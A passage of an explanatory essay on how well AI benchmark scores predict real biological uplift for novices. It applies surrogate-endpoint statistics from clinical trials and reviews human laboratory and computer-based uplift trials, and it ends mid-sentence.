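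p(θ | y) × p(α, β | θ, z)

In a full joint fit, the first term would be p(θ | y, z), so the trial results would also affect the estimate of θ. The cut version removes that effect but still carries the uncertainty in θ into the estimate of the link. *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap* (2021) calls such distributions the natural probabilistic counterpart of two-stage estimators.

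If the target part is right, cutting the feedback discards useful information. The loss is small when good benchmarks have already measured θ precisely, but larger for a system with only one noisy score, where a well-run trial could reveal a lot about its capability. *Better together?* (Jacob, Murray and colleagues, 2017) proposes formal criteria for choosing between a full joint fit and a fit in separate parts.

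An analyst can also fit the model with and without the cut and compare the results. In the worked example, the cut version would leave the system's capability at 0.50, and the trial result of 2.0 would lie 2.87 prediction errors above the predicted 0.45. If the model with a ρ of 0.9 is right, a result that high has a 0.2 percent chance of occurring. Such an unlikely result is a good reason to check the trial and the assumed link before letting it change the scale.

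## Measuring how strongly the proxies track the target

In the made-up example, whether ρ was 0.9 or 0.5 mattered much more than how many benchmarks the system had taken. For real systems nobody knows ρ, so an evaluator has to estimate it. Medical statisticians have worked on this kind of estimate since the late 1980s, first with a strict yes-or-no criterion and later by measuring correlations.

### Prentice's criterion

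Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a surrogate by what it lets researchers conclude. A test of whether treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. To make this usable, he proposed a criterion that researchers can check against data. If S is the surrogate, T the true outcome and G the treatment group, the criterion is

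f(T | S, G) = f(T | S)

The surrogate must predict the outcome, and once researchers know a patient's surrogate measurements, knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve that prediction. Together, these conditions mean that the treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to pass through the surrogate. The CAST drugs failed this test because patients taking them had fewer extra heartbeats but died more often.

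Prentice called the criterion "rather restrictive", and one of his examples shows why. Researchers wanted to evaluate breast cancer screening by counting advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" had to be broad enough that the cancers it left out caused almost no deaths, but narrow enough that women with an advanced cancer faced the same risk of death whether or not they had been screened. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

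A surrogate in Prentice's sense is also valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may work as a surrogate when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but he thought it unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a biology quiz might be a good proxy for comparing models that learned different amounts of biology, but useless for comparing two sets of safeguards on the same model.

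Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) explain in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* that the criterion is also difficult to test. They used data from 190 patients with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. The patients received either interferon-α or a placebo. The true outcome was losing at least three lines of vision on an eye chart within a year, and the surrogate was losing at least two lines within six months. The table shows how many patients in each group had the true outcome.

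| Result at six months | Placebo | Interferon-α |
|---|---|---|
| Lost fewer than two lines | 9 of 65 (13.8%) | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Lost two or more lines | 30 of 38 (78.9%) | 38 of 47 (80.9%) |

Prentice's criterion requires the two percentages in each row to be equal apart from chance. In the top row they differ by 8.7 points, with a 95 percent interval from −7 to 24 points, so the data are consistent with the criterion but also with a large violation of it. Buyse and Molenberghs point out that researchers would have to establish that the difference is zero, and a non-significant test result doesn't establish that. Small trials are less likely to detect a difference, so a surrogate passes more easily when the evidence is poor.

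In 1992 Freedman and colleagues proposed a less strict measure, the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains. Researchers estimate the treatment's effect with and without adjusting for the surrogate to see how much of it disappears. Molenberghs gives an estimate of 0.51 for a surrogate in colorectal cancer, with a 95 percent interval from −4.97 to 5.99. For ovarian cancer the estimate was 1.34, although a proportion can't exceed 1. According to Buyse and Molenberghs, the measure is usable only when the treatment has a massively significant effect on the true outcome, which is rare.

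### Agreement between patients and agreement between trials

A single trial gives one effect on the surrogate and one on the outcome, and a line through one point says little about the next treatment. From the late 1990s, statisticians therefore combined several trials. For patient j in trial i, the basic model is

S_ij = μ_Si + a_i G_ij + ε_Sij

T_ij = μ_Ti + b_i G_ij + ε_Tij

where G is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others. The constants a_i and b_i are the treatment's effects on the surrogate and the outcome in that trial, and the ε terms are the remaining differences between patients.

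The *individual-level association* is the correlation between ε_S and ε_T. It is high when patients who do better on the surrogate than others in their treatment group also do better on the outcome. The *trial-level association* is the correlation between a_i and b_i across trials. *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) describes it as a measure of how well the treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Researchers usually report the square of each correlation, and they need the trial-level R² to predict a new treatment's effect.

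Researchers usually make the estimate in two stages, first estimating a_i and b_i separately in each trial and then regressing the b's on the a's across trials. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain that the original method fitted everything at once, but required so much computation that the two-stage version became preferable.

Molenberghs reports a trial-level R² of 0.94 and an individual-level R² of 0.89 for time to progression or death as a surrogate for survival in ovarian cancer. In the macular degeneration study, the figures for sight at six months as a surrogate for sight at one year were 0.69 and 0.48. That study was a single trial, so the analysis treated its 36 hospitals and clinics as separate trials. In a schizophrenia study, dividing the patients into 29 units instead of 138 changed the trial-level R² only from 0.56 to 0.58, but the choice of unit matters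 much more for AI.

### Four claims about a test of a language model

Schultzberg applied these ideas to offline tests of AI products and separated four claims that people make when they call such a test valid. The last column of the table adds a counterpart for biological uplift.

| Claim | What the evidence compares | Usual evidence | Counterpart for uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-level | Single answers | An automatic grader agrees with human graders | The grader marks laboratory advice as experts would |
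| Cross-system | Models | A benchmark ranks models as people do | Models with higher scores give more uplift |
| Unit-level | Users within one experiment | Surrogate and outcome for the same users | Novices who get better advice finish more often |
| Trial-level | Changes to a system | Effects of many past changes on both measures | Changes that raise the score also raise uplift |

Developers mostly collect evidence for output-level and cross-system claims, while a decision about a change depends on the trial-level one. Schultzberg proves that unit-level evidence can't replace it, by constructing a case where Prentice's criterion holds perfectly in every experiment and the surrogate still predicts nothing about a new change. In each experiment, the change raises the surrogate by 1 or 2, and the outcome depends only on the surrogate. But the slope of that dependence differs between experiments,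 so that four combinations are equally common:

| Effect on the surrogate | Slope from surrogate to outcome | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Whether the surrogate rises by 1 or by 2, the change is equally likely to help or harm users.

The effect on a surrogate can also predict the effect on the outcome exactly even though the surrogate fails Prentice's criterion in every experiment. Suppose that each change raises the surrogate and the outcome by the same amount, that this amount differs between changes, and that all other variation in the two is unrelated. The effect on the surrogate then equals the effect on the outcome. But within an experiment, a user's surrogate score is only a noisy sign of whether that user got the new version. Knowing which version the user got therefore still improves the prediction of the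 outcome, which violates the criterion.

For dangerous capabilities, the individual-level association is usually unavailable. In an uplift trial, the AI system is the treatment and the novices are the patients. The benchmark score belongs to the system, so all novices using the same system share one score, which cannot correlate with differences in their individual results. The link ρ is therefore a correlation between systems, and each system contributes one benchmark score and one uplift estimate, however many novices take part.

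### Attenuation

Researchers see only estimates of the true effects, and errors in those estimates make the link between proxy and target look weaker than it is. This is called *attenuation*. In Schultzberg's example, the developers of a customer-support agent have measured how 200 past changes affected both its score on an offline test and the share of customers whose problem it solves.

In percentage points squared, the true effects on the test have a variance of 4, and measurement error adds 1. The reliability is 4/5 = 0.8. The true effects on customers have a variance of 0.09, and error adds another 0.09, so the reliability is 0.5. If the true effects have an R² of 0.6, the developers will on average observe about

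0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

The reason is that R² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances. Independent errors leave the covariance at about 0.465 but increase both variances:

True effects: 0.465² / (4 × 0.09) = 0.60

Observed effects: 0.465² / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

To correct for this, the developers use each experiment's standard error to estimate how much variance the errors add. They subtract the average error variance from each observed variance, leave the covariance unchanged and recalculate R².

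Schultzberg tested the correction on simulated sets of 200 changes. These were the results when the true R² was 0.5:

| Error variance compared with true variance | Average R² without correction | Average R² with correction | Typical error of one corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Equal | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Twice | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

The correction removes most of the bias, but a single estimate can still be far off, even with 200 changes. When the link was weak and the data very noisy (a true R² of 0.2 and twice as much error as signal), the corrected estimates had a typical error of 0.24, compared with 0.17 for the uncorrected ones.

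Uplift trials are probably noisy enough to attenuate their correlations with benchmarks substantially. Suppose 75 novices work with a system and 75 without it, and their success rates are 20 and 10 percent. The standard error of the 10-point difference is 5.8 points. If the true differences vary across systems with a standard deviation of 6 points, the reliability of the trial results is only about 0.5. If such trials were compared with the three benchmarks in the worked example, which had a reliability of 0.875, a true correlation of 0.9 would appear as 0.60 and a true correlation of 0.5 as 0.33.

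A joint model makes the same correction automatically because it has separate terms for the errors in the benchmarks and in the trial. The corrected link relates error-free quantities, so when the evaluator uses it to predict the target for a new system, they have to include the uncertainty in that system's score.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. In Schultzberg's simulations with a true R² of 0.60, the average estimate was 0.86 when the errors correlated at 0.3 and 0.98 when they correlated at 0.5. Errors could be correlated in an uplift study if researchers scored a system's advice using conversations with the same novices whose success they were measuring. A group of unusually skilled novices would ask better questions, get better answers and finish more tasks, which would make the proxy appear to track the target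 more closely than it does.

Incorrect standard errors also bias the estimate. When the reported standard errors were 20 percent too small, the correction removed too little noise and the estimate fell to 0.34, which understates how strongly the proxy tracks the target.

Selection is a more serious problem. If a team runs live experiments only on changes that did better than average on the offline test, the remaining effects vary less, and the usual correction may subtract more noise than they contain. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the calculation gives an R² of 1 when the true value is 0.6. AI developers select in the same way if they run trials with people only after benchmark scores become worrying. A joint model can account for this if it also includes the scores of systems that had no trial, as can a likelihood that includes the selection rule.

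Correcting for random noise does not remove systematic error in the proxy. Many benchmarks use a language model to grade answers. If the grader is equally inaccurate for two versions of a system, it only shrinks the measured difference between them and leaves R² unchanged. But suppose it marks 90 percent of the old version's good answers as good and only 87 percent of the new version's, perhaps because the new version writes in a different style. In Schultzberg's example, a real improvement of 2 points then appears as a loss of 0.25 points, and adding questions makes this wrong estimate more precise. Having people grade a sample of answers from both versions would reveal the problem.

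### What plays the part of a trial

In medicine, each trial usually compares a treatment with a control and provides one pair of effects. For AI, the analyst has to choose what provides each pair, and that choice determines what the correlation measures.

The obvious unit of analysis is the model. Each model has a benchmark score and, if someone has run a trial, a measured uplift. This suits an evaluator who wants to predict how much uplift a new model gives overall. But models from the same family provide partly redundant data, so 40 models from eight families may provide little more information than one model from each family would.

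Treating each model family as one unit avoids counting related models as independent evidence, but leaves very few units. It also discards comparisons within families, which can be the most informative because two models with the same training data but different scores are easier to compare than two models that differ in everything.

The third choice of unit, and the one Schultzberg uses, is a change to a model, such as additional training, more reasoning or a new version. It suits a developer who wants to know whether an update has made a model more dangerous. It is also the closest to a medical treatment, because most other things stay the same.

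Whichever unit the analyst chooses, the trials also have to be comparable. Suppose one trial of older models used inexperienced volunteers and a later trial of newer models used biology students. Some of the increase in success would come from the change in volunteers, but because the newer models also have higher benchmark scores, it would make the link between scores and success look stronger. Measuring uplift against a comparison group in the same trial removes much of this problem, but not all of it, since students may also get more out of the same system.

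### Two quantities that both rise with time

Benchmark scores and many other properties of AI models have risen together for years, so they correlate across models even if neither helps predict the other once a model's release date is known.

Suppose a developer releases eight models. With each release, the benchmark score rises by 5 points and the uplift, measured as a difference in success rates, rises by 2 points. Both also vary around their trends by independent random amounts, with standard deviations of 5 and 2 points. A model that is above the trend on the benchmark is therefore no more likely to be above the trend on uplift. But the trend accounts for 84 percent of the variance in each quantity, so the correlation across the eight models will be about 0.84.

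Correlating the changes between successive releases shows whether the benchmark tracks uplift beyond their common trend. If the score changes by 5 points plus a random amount with each release, and uplift changes by 2 points plus an unrelated random amount, the expected correlation between the changes is about zero, because the constant parts don't affect a correlation. If the benchmark did track uplift beyond the common trend, releases with unusually large gains on the benchmark would also tend to have unusually large gains in uplift.

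Scores on real benchmarks are very strongly correlated across models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) analysed 24 base models and 22 chat models. In each group, one capability component explained most of the variance in benchmark scores (72 percent for base models and 71 percent for chat models) and had a correlation of 0.96 with the logarithm of training compute. Among the chat models, that component also had a correlation of 0.80 with the average score on ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement. ETHICS scores would probably correlate with biological uplift across such models too, even though ETHICS does not test laboratory advice.

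A shared trend can still be useful for prediction. If uplift has grown with general capability and continues to do so, a high score is evidence of high uplift, and an evaluator should keep that part of the prediction. But release date or training compute might predict uplift just as well. A benchmark is worth including in the model if it improves on their predictions, and the comparison of changes is one way to test whether it does.

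Comparing changes between releases makes measurement error a bigger problem, because subtracting one noisy measurement from another combines their errors. Suppose the true changes vary with a standard deviation of 1, and each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of an observed change is then 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so its reliability is one third. If this applies to both the benchmark and the uplift, even a perfect correlation between the true changes would appear as a correlation of only 0.33. Eight models also give only seven changes, and these are not independent, because an unusually high result for one model makes the change before it look larger and the change after it look smaller. A correlation near zero would therefore be weak evidence that the benchmark is useless.

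Deliberately changing a model's training would be more informative. A developer could train two versions of a model that differ only in how much biology text they learned from, test both on the benchmark, and have novices use both. Release dates could not explain the result, and this would be closer to a randomised treatment than any comparison of published models, but each pair would need its own trial.

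### Pooling unlike groups

A correlation can also arise from mixing two groups, even if there is no link within either of them. In Schultzberg's example, the groups are equally common, and in each of them the proxy and the target are unrelated and have a variance of 1. Both averages are −3 in one group and 3 in the other. The difference between the groups adds 9 to each variance and 9 to the covariance, so the combined data have

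R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

The correlation is 0.9, as high as the strong link in the worked example, but it comes entirely from differences between groups of systems.

Suppose one group contains small, old models and the other contains large, recent ones. A regression through all the data has a slope of 0.9. For a recent model that scores 1 on the proxy, which is low for its group, the regression predicts a target of 0.9. Recent models average 3 on the target whatever their proxy score, so the prediction is more than two standard deviations too low. An evaluator could conclude from the proxy that a dangerous model is safe, even though the overall R² is high.

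Pooling different kinds of changes also distorts partial links between proxy and target. In a simulation, Schultzberg combined two groups of changes with R² values of 0.72 and 0.02, meant to resemble prompt changes and full model replacements. The combined R² was 0.27, which describes neither group. He considers validating benchmarks across models the extreme case of this mistake, because it pools systems with very different capabilities and then applies the result to small product changes.

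That criticism is strongest when the decision concerns a small change. The difference between weak and strong models is informative if the question is whether a model is closer to the weakest or the strongest in the data. But evaluators of dangerous capabilities mostly need to distinguish between recent, strong models, and for that purpose the only relevant evidence is how closely the proxies track the target among those models.

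Schultzberg recommends defining the groups before estimating the link, then testing whether the slope is the same in each. He also suggests predicting the results of changes that the analyst left out of the fit. If the link holds, a regression of the actual results on the predicted ones should have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Both tests need several results in every group, which uplift research does not yet have.

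### The cost of few pairs

Even when the systems are comparable and the measurements good, a handful of pairs leaves the link very uncertain. The standard 95 percent interval for a correlation r from n independent pairs starts with a transformation:

½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) ± 1.96/√(n − 3)

For an observed correlation of 0.8 and eight systems, this is 1.10 ± 0.88, or 0.22 to 1.98. Converting the ends back to correlations gives 0.22 to 0.96. The last column of the table shows what each interval means for a prediction, assuming normal distributions and a perfectly measured capability.

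| Independent systems | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.8 | Width of the prediction interval compared with no benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.22 to 0.96 | 27% to 98% |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 | 40% to 83% |
| 40 | 0.65 to 0.89 | 46% to 76% |
| 75 | 0.70 to 0.87 | 49% to 71% |

With eight systems, the benchmark might remove almost three quarters of the uncertainty about the target or almost none of it. Vaccaro and colleagues found at most three named models for any one task, and with three systems the formula divides by zero and gives no interval.

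Some medical authorities account for this uncertainty. Weir and Taylor report that Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower end of the 95 percent interval for the correlation is at least 0.85. An evaluator with eight AI systems would need an observed correlation of 0.97 to meet that standard, and one with 40 systems would need 0.92. Regulators are often less demanding. Weir and Taylor describe a review of FDA cancer approvals in which 61 percent had no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality, and only 5 percent had a high one.

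Trying many benchmarks makes a small sample even less trustworthy. Suppose an evaluator has eight systems and 40 benchmarks whose scores are unrelated to the target and to each other. There is about a 66 percent chance that at least one benchmark will have a correlation with the target above 0.7. Drug and vaccine researchers face an extreme version of this problem when they search thousands of genes for a surrogate. Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, control the rate of false discoveries and recommend selecting markers on one part of the data and evaluating them on another. Eight systems are too few to split, so an evaluator would do better to choose benchmarks in advance, based on their content.

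### Surrogate indices and the assumptions behind them

A few trials can reveal little about how well a proxy tracks its target, even when each trial is very large. In *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, Stijven and Gilbert used six sets of results from COVID-19 vaccine trials, with more than 100,000 participants in all, to test whether a vaccine's effect on antibodies predicts its effect on symptomatic infection. For antibodies that neutralise the original strain of the virus, the trial-level correlation was 0.47, with a 95 percent interval from −0.28 to 0.79. After they adjusted the measurements for the strains circulating during each trial, the correlation rose to 0.77 (0.12 to 0.91).

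The surrogate index predicts infection from a participant's antibodies, age, sex, weight and other risk factors. It was estimated from the individual participants because choosing the formula with the highest correlation across six trials would mostly fit noise. With the adjusted antibody measurements, the index had a correlation of 0.88 (0.34 to 0.95).

They then altered the data to see what would narrow that interval. When they kept six trials but cut the error variances to a quarter, the interval ran from 0.43 to 0.93. When they instead copied each trial four times to make 24, it ran from 0.78 to 0.93. If this carries over to uplift research, researchers with a fixed number of volunteers will learn more about the link by testing many systems with small groups than by testing a few systems with large groups. This works only up to a point, since groups that are too small make each result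 very noisy.

The index itself transfers less well to AI benchmarks. Antibody levels vary from person to person, so researchers can estimate the formula from thousands of vaccinated individuals. A benchmark score is the same for everyone who uses the same AI system, so an index of benchmarks has only as many different values as there are systems. Researchers could build an index from something that varies between novices, such as the accuracy of the advice each one received, but they would still need a way to predict that accuracy from the benchmarks.

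The index would predict effects on infection perfectly if two assumptions held. The first, surrogacy, is essentially Prentice's criterion, that people with the same antibody levels and other characteristics have the same risk of infection whether or not they were vaccinated. The second, comparability, is that the same formula holds in every trial. Stijven and Gilbert expect both assumptions to fail in most applications, but they don't need either to evaluate the index, because the estimated correlation measures how well it works even when they fail.

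These methods still need other assumptions that the data can't confirm. The estimated effects in each trial must be right on average, and so must their stated error variances. The available trials must also be a random sample from a population that includes the trials researchers want to apply the result to. In the vaccine study, that population was every late-stage COVID-19 vaccine trial that someone could have run in 2020 and 2021, which Stijven and Gilbert admit is vague. They excluded previously infected people from the main analysis because those people's immune systems respond differently.

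For AI, the corresponding population would be all the systems developers could have built with similar methods at a similar level of capability. A new system stronger than every system in the trials is not a random draw from that population, however narrow the interval for ρ is.

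## What trials with people show about benchmark scores

By early 2025, language models were beating specialists on biology benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of experts on virology troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to a co-author of the largest laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), which tests AI systems. These scores did not show how much the models would help an untrained person at a laboratory bench.

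### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial that Hong and colleagues describe. It recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks.

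People in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Active Site chose these developers because their models led on biology benchmarks relevant to the tasks, including VCT. The trial therefore compared high-scoring models with no model. It included no weak model, so it could not test whether a lower score means less help.

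Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones, and work without help from other people. The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from. The preregistered main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

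| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

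The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome and better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 percent of the AI group and 62.5 percent of the internet group succeeded at this task (p = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, so a single result near the usual cutoff is modest evidence.

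After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 percent probability that the effect is positive. They also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. This count overstates the evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist.

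### Nine completions

Only nine people completed the core workflow, four with AI and five without. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded and one fewer in the other group, the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's would have been 1.48 instead of 0.79. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* warns that one or two lucky participants can substantially change the main result.

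The researchers assumed that 18.8 percent of people would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. But only 6.6 percent of the internet group succeeded. Doubling the odds of success would raise that rate to 12.3 percent, and the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting such a rise. A 90 percent chance would require roughly 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as took part.

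With 4 successes among 77 people, the true completion rate with AI could plausibly be from 2 to 13 percent, so the result is a noisy measurement of the target. It makes a very large effect unlikely, but it does not show that AI had no effect.

A joint model can take this uncertainty into account. If the target z is the change in the log odds of success, the estimate is −0.25 (standard error 0.69) for the core workflow and 0.58 (standard error 0.34) for growing cells. Suppose that true values of z vary between systems with a standard deviation of 0.69, so that the odds of success are twice as high with a system one standard deviation above average as with an average one. Trials of this size would then measure the workflow target with a reliability of only 0.50, and the cell target with 0.81.

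An evaluator can therefore estimate a link more precisely by using growing cells as the target, but then has to infer from success at growing cells whether people could complete the whole workflow. Growing cells is only one part of the workflow, and most of the people who managed it failed at the rest.

### What forecasters had expected

The low completion rates surprised most experts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions of the main outcome from 77 forecasters before they were told the results. The forecasters were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median forecast was that 12 percent of participants would complete the workflow without AI and 27 percent with it.

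The virologists' median forecasts, 30 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, were the furthest from the actual rates. The superforecasters' medians, 8 and 16 percent, were the closest. But the virologists expected AI to raise the rate by the smallest factor, about 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a factor of about 2. The virologists may have misjudged how hard the tasks are for beginners more than how much AI adds.

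For the full group, the forecasts imply a ratio of 2.25, which is within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial's results clearly contradict the forecast of a 27 percent completion rate, but they do not rule out that AI had roughly the relative effect forecasters expected.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. After learning the trial results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The forecasters then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25 percent of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 5 percent of those without it. Their median estimate for that case was 0.7 percent. The laboratory trial is therefore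 also a proxy for a more distant outcome, and the only evidence linking the two is expert judgement.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on biology tasks done at a computer. Novices worked on questions from eight benchmarks and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, a ratio of about 3.4. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

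The benchmarks varied a good deal:

| Benchmark | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| ABC-Bench, DNA design task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight benchmarks on which AI did not help. Zhang and colleagues think this is because both groups received the published paper that describes the method, so participants only had to interpret the source and did not have to find it. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, and the models sometimes refused to answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about what AI contributes.

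The sample was also small. Ten people from outside science and engineering answered the questions on six of the benchmarks, switching between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding and agentic tasks, usually one task each. Each of the ten gave many answers, which makes the comparison between working with and without AI more precise for them but is less informative about how other novices would do.

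The study also tested the models alone, the comparison that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 60.5 percent and novices using models scored 42.2 percent. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2 percent and the novices scored 25.3 percent. The novices matched the average model on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, they scored 27.8 percent, while the best model alone scored 21.1 percent. A few participants had found some of that exam's questions online, which may have helped them.

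Novices with AI scored from about half as much as a model alone to about a third more, depending on the benchmark. A model's own score therefore does not determine what a novice will achieve with it, even when the proxy and the target consist of the same questions, which should be the easiest case for predicting one from the other.

### Why the two results differ

Differences between the models can't explain much of the gap, because both studies included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Refusals don't explain it either, since the laboratory models had no safety classifiers and about 90 percent of the novices in the computer study showed no sign of trouble getting past safeguards. Chance is also unlikely to explain it. The odds ratio was 1.8 (95 percent interval 0.9 to 3.5) for growing cells and 0.8 (0.2 to 3.0) for the core workflow. Both intervals lie below 4.16, the odds ratio in the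 computer study.

An important difference is that a novice answering a multiple-choice question only has to recognise the model's correct reply and submit it, while a novice in the laboratory has to carry out the model's advice correctly, often over several days. Both laboratory groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because video shows movements and the appearance of healthy cells better than text does.

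The novices at computers also started with a well-posed question, written by specialists in the right technical terms, which they could copy into the model. Novices in the laboratory first had to notice that something had gone wrong and then describe it without knowing which details mattered. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts benefit more from the same models because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. Benchmarks written by experts may therefore be better at predicting how much a model helps experts than how much it helps novices.

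Some participants may also have used the models badly. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph is often the easiest way to show what is wrong with an experiment. Some of the novices who worked at computers had experience testing language models or writing prompts. However, people in the laboratory who used the models more did not clearly do better at growing cells (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73), so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

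Participants' ability mattered at least as much as access to AI. In the cell-growing task, one extra standard deviation on a test of non-verbal reasoning multiplied the odds of success by 1.91, slightly more than AI access did. In the joint model's equation, such differences between people belong to u, the part of the target that a system's capability does not explain. Random assignment balances these differences within a trial, but trials with different participants can still find different uplift if more able people benefit more from the same model. Hong and colleagues found no sign that they do, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule it out.

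The METR essay adds that a trial like this may underestimate what people could achieve in practice, because users take time to learn and other companies may need months to build tools around a new model. A determined attacker might also have more than eight weeks. But Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, so the trial could also overestimate what an attacker could do. Benchmark scores don't account for these factors either.

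### Mistaken advice or missing skill

A popular explanation of the laboratory result was that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only through practice. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND tested this explanation on the DNA task. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them. This is a design problem that a language model could in principle solve completely.

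In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 requested the correct ones. Only 12 succeeded, so nearly all the failures seemed to have happened during the lab work. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' notebooks to see what each person had used in the final attempt. Twenty-seven had used the wrong pieces, and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method.

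| | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a workable design | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate with a workable design | 21% | 41% |
| Failed because of the design | 4 | 31 |
| Failed after a workable design | 44 | 17 |

The recount and the incorrect advice in the transcripts change the likely explanation for many of the failures, but manual skill is still relevant. More than half of the people with a workable design still failed, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 31 with a faulty design might have failed at the bench anyway.

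If all 60 people had started with a workable design and succeeded at the same 41 percent rate, about 25 of the 77, or 32 percent, would have completed the task. The actual rate was 16 percent with AI and 18 percent without it. The 32 percent figure is rough and probably too high, because people who found a workable design may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, correct advice on this one step could plausibly have turned the AI group's slight disadvantage into a clear advantage.

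Active Site had selected the models partly for their scores on a benchmark of DNA assembly problems, but they then gave novices wrong answers to a problem of that kind. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do. A benchmark whose questions contain all the necessary details would miss this weakness. Questions taken from novices' actual conversations might be a better proxy, and evaluators could test every new system on them without running another trial.

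When asked the questions from the trial, 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. The forecasters, who had seen the 2025 results but not this reanalysis, expected little change. Their median forecast was that 7 percent of an AI group would complete the workflow in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat. If better advice doubled success at assembling DNA and completions of the whole workflow rose in proportion, the completion rate would already be about 10 percent, though most novices would still fail.

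### Counting the pairs

Participants in both the Active Site trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues could combine models, so neither study provides both a benchmark score and an uplift for any single system. In the laboratory, OpenAI models produced about 42 percent of the text that participants received, Gemini models 33 percent and Claude models 26 percent.

The review by Vaccaro and colleagues lists nine public results or sets of results on harmful tasks. Five of them include an uplift ratio:

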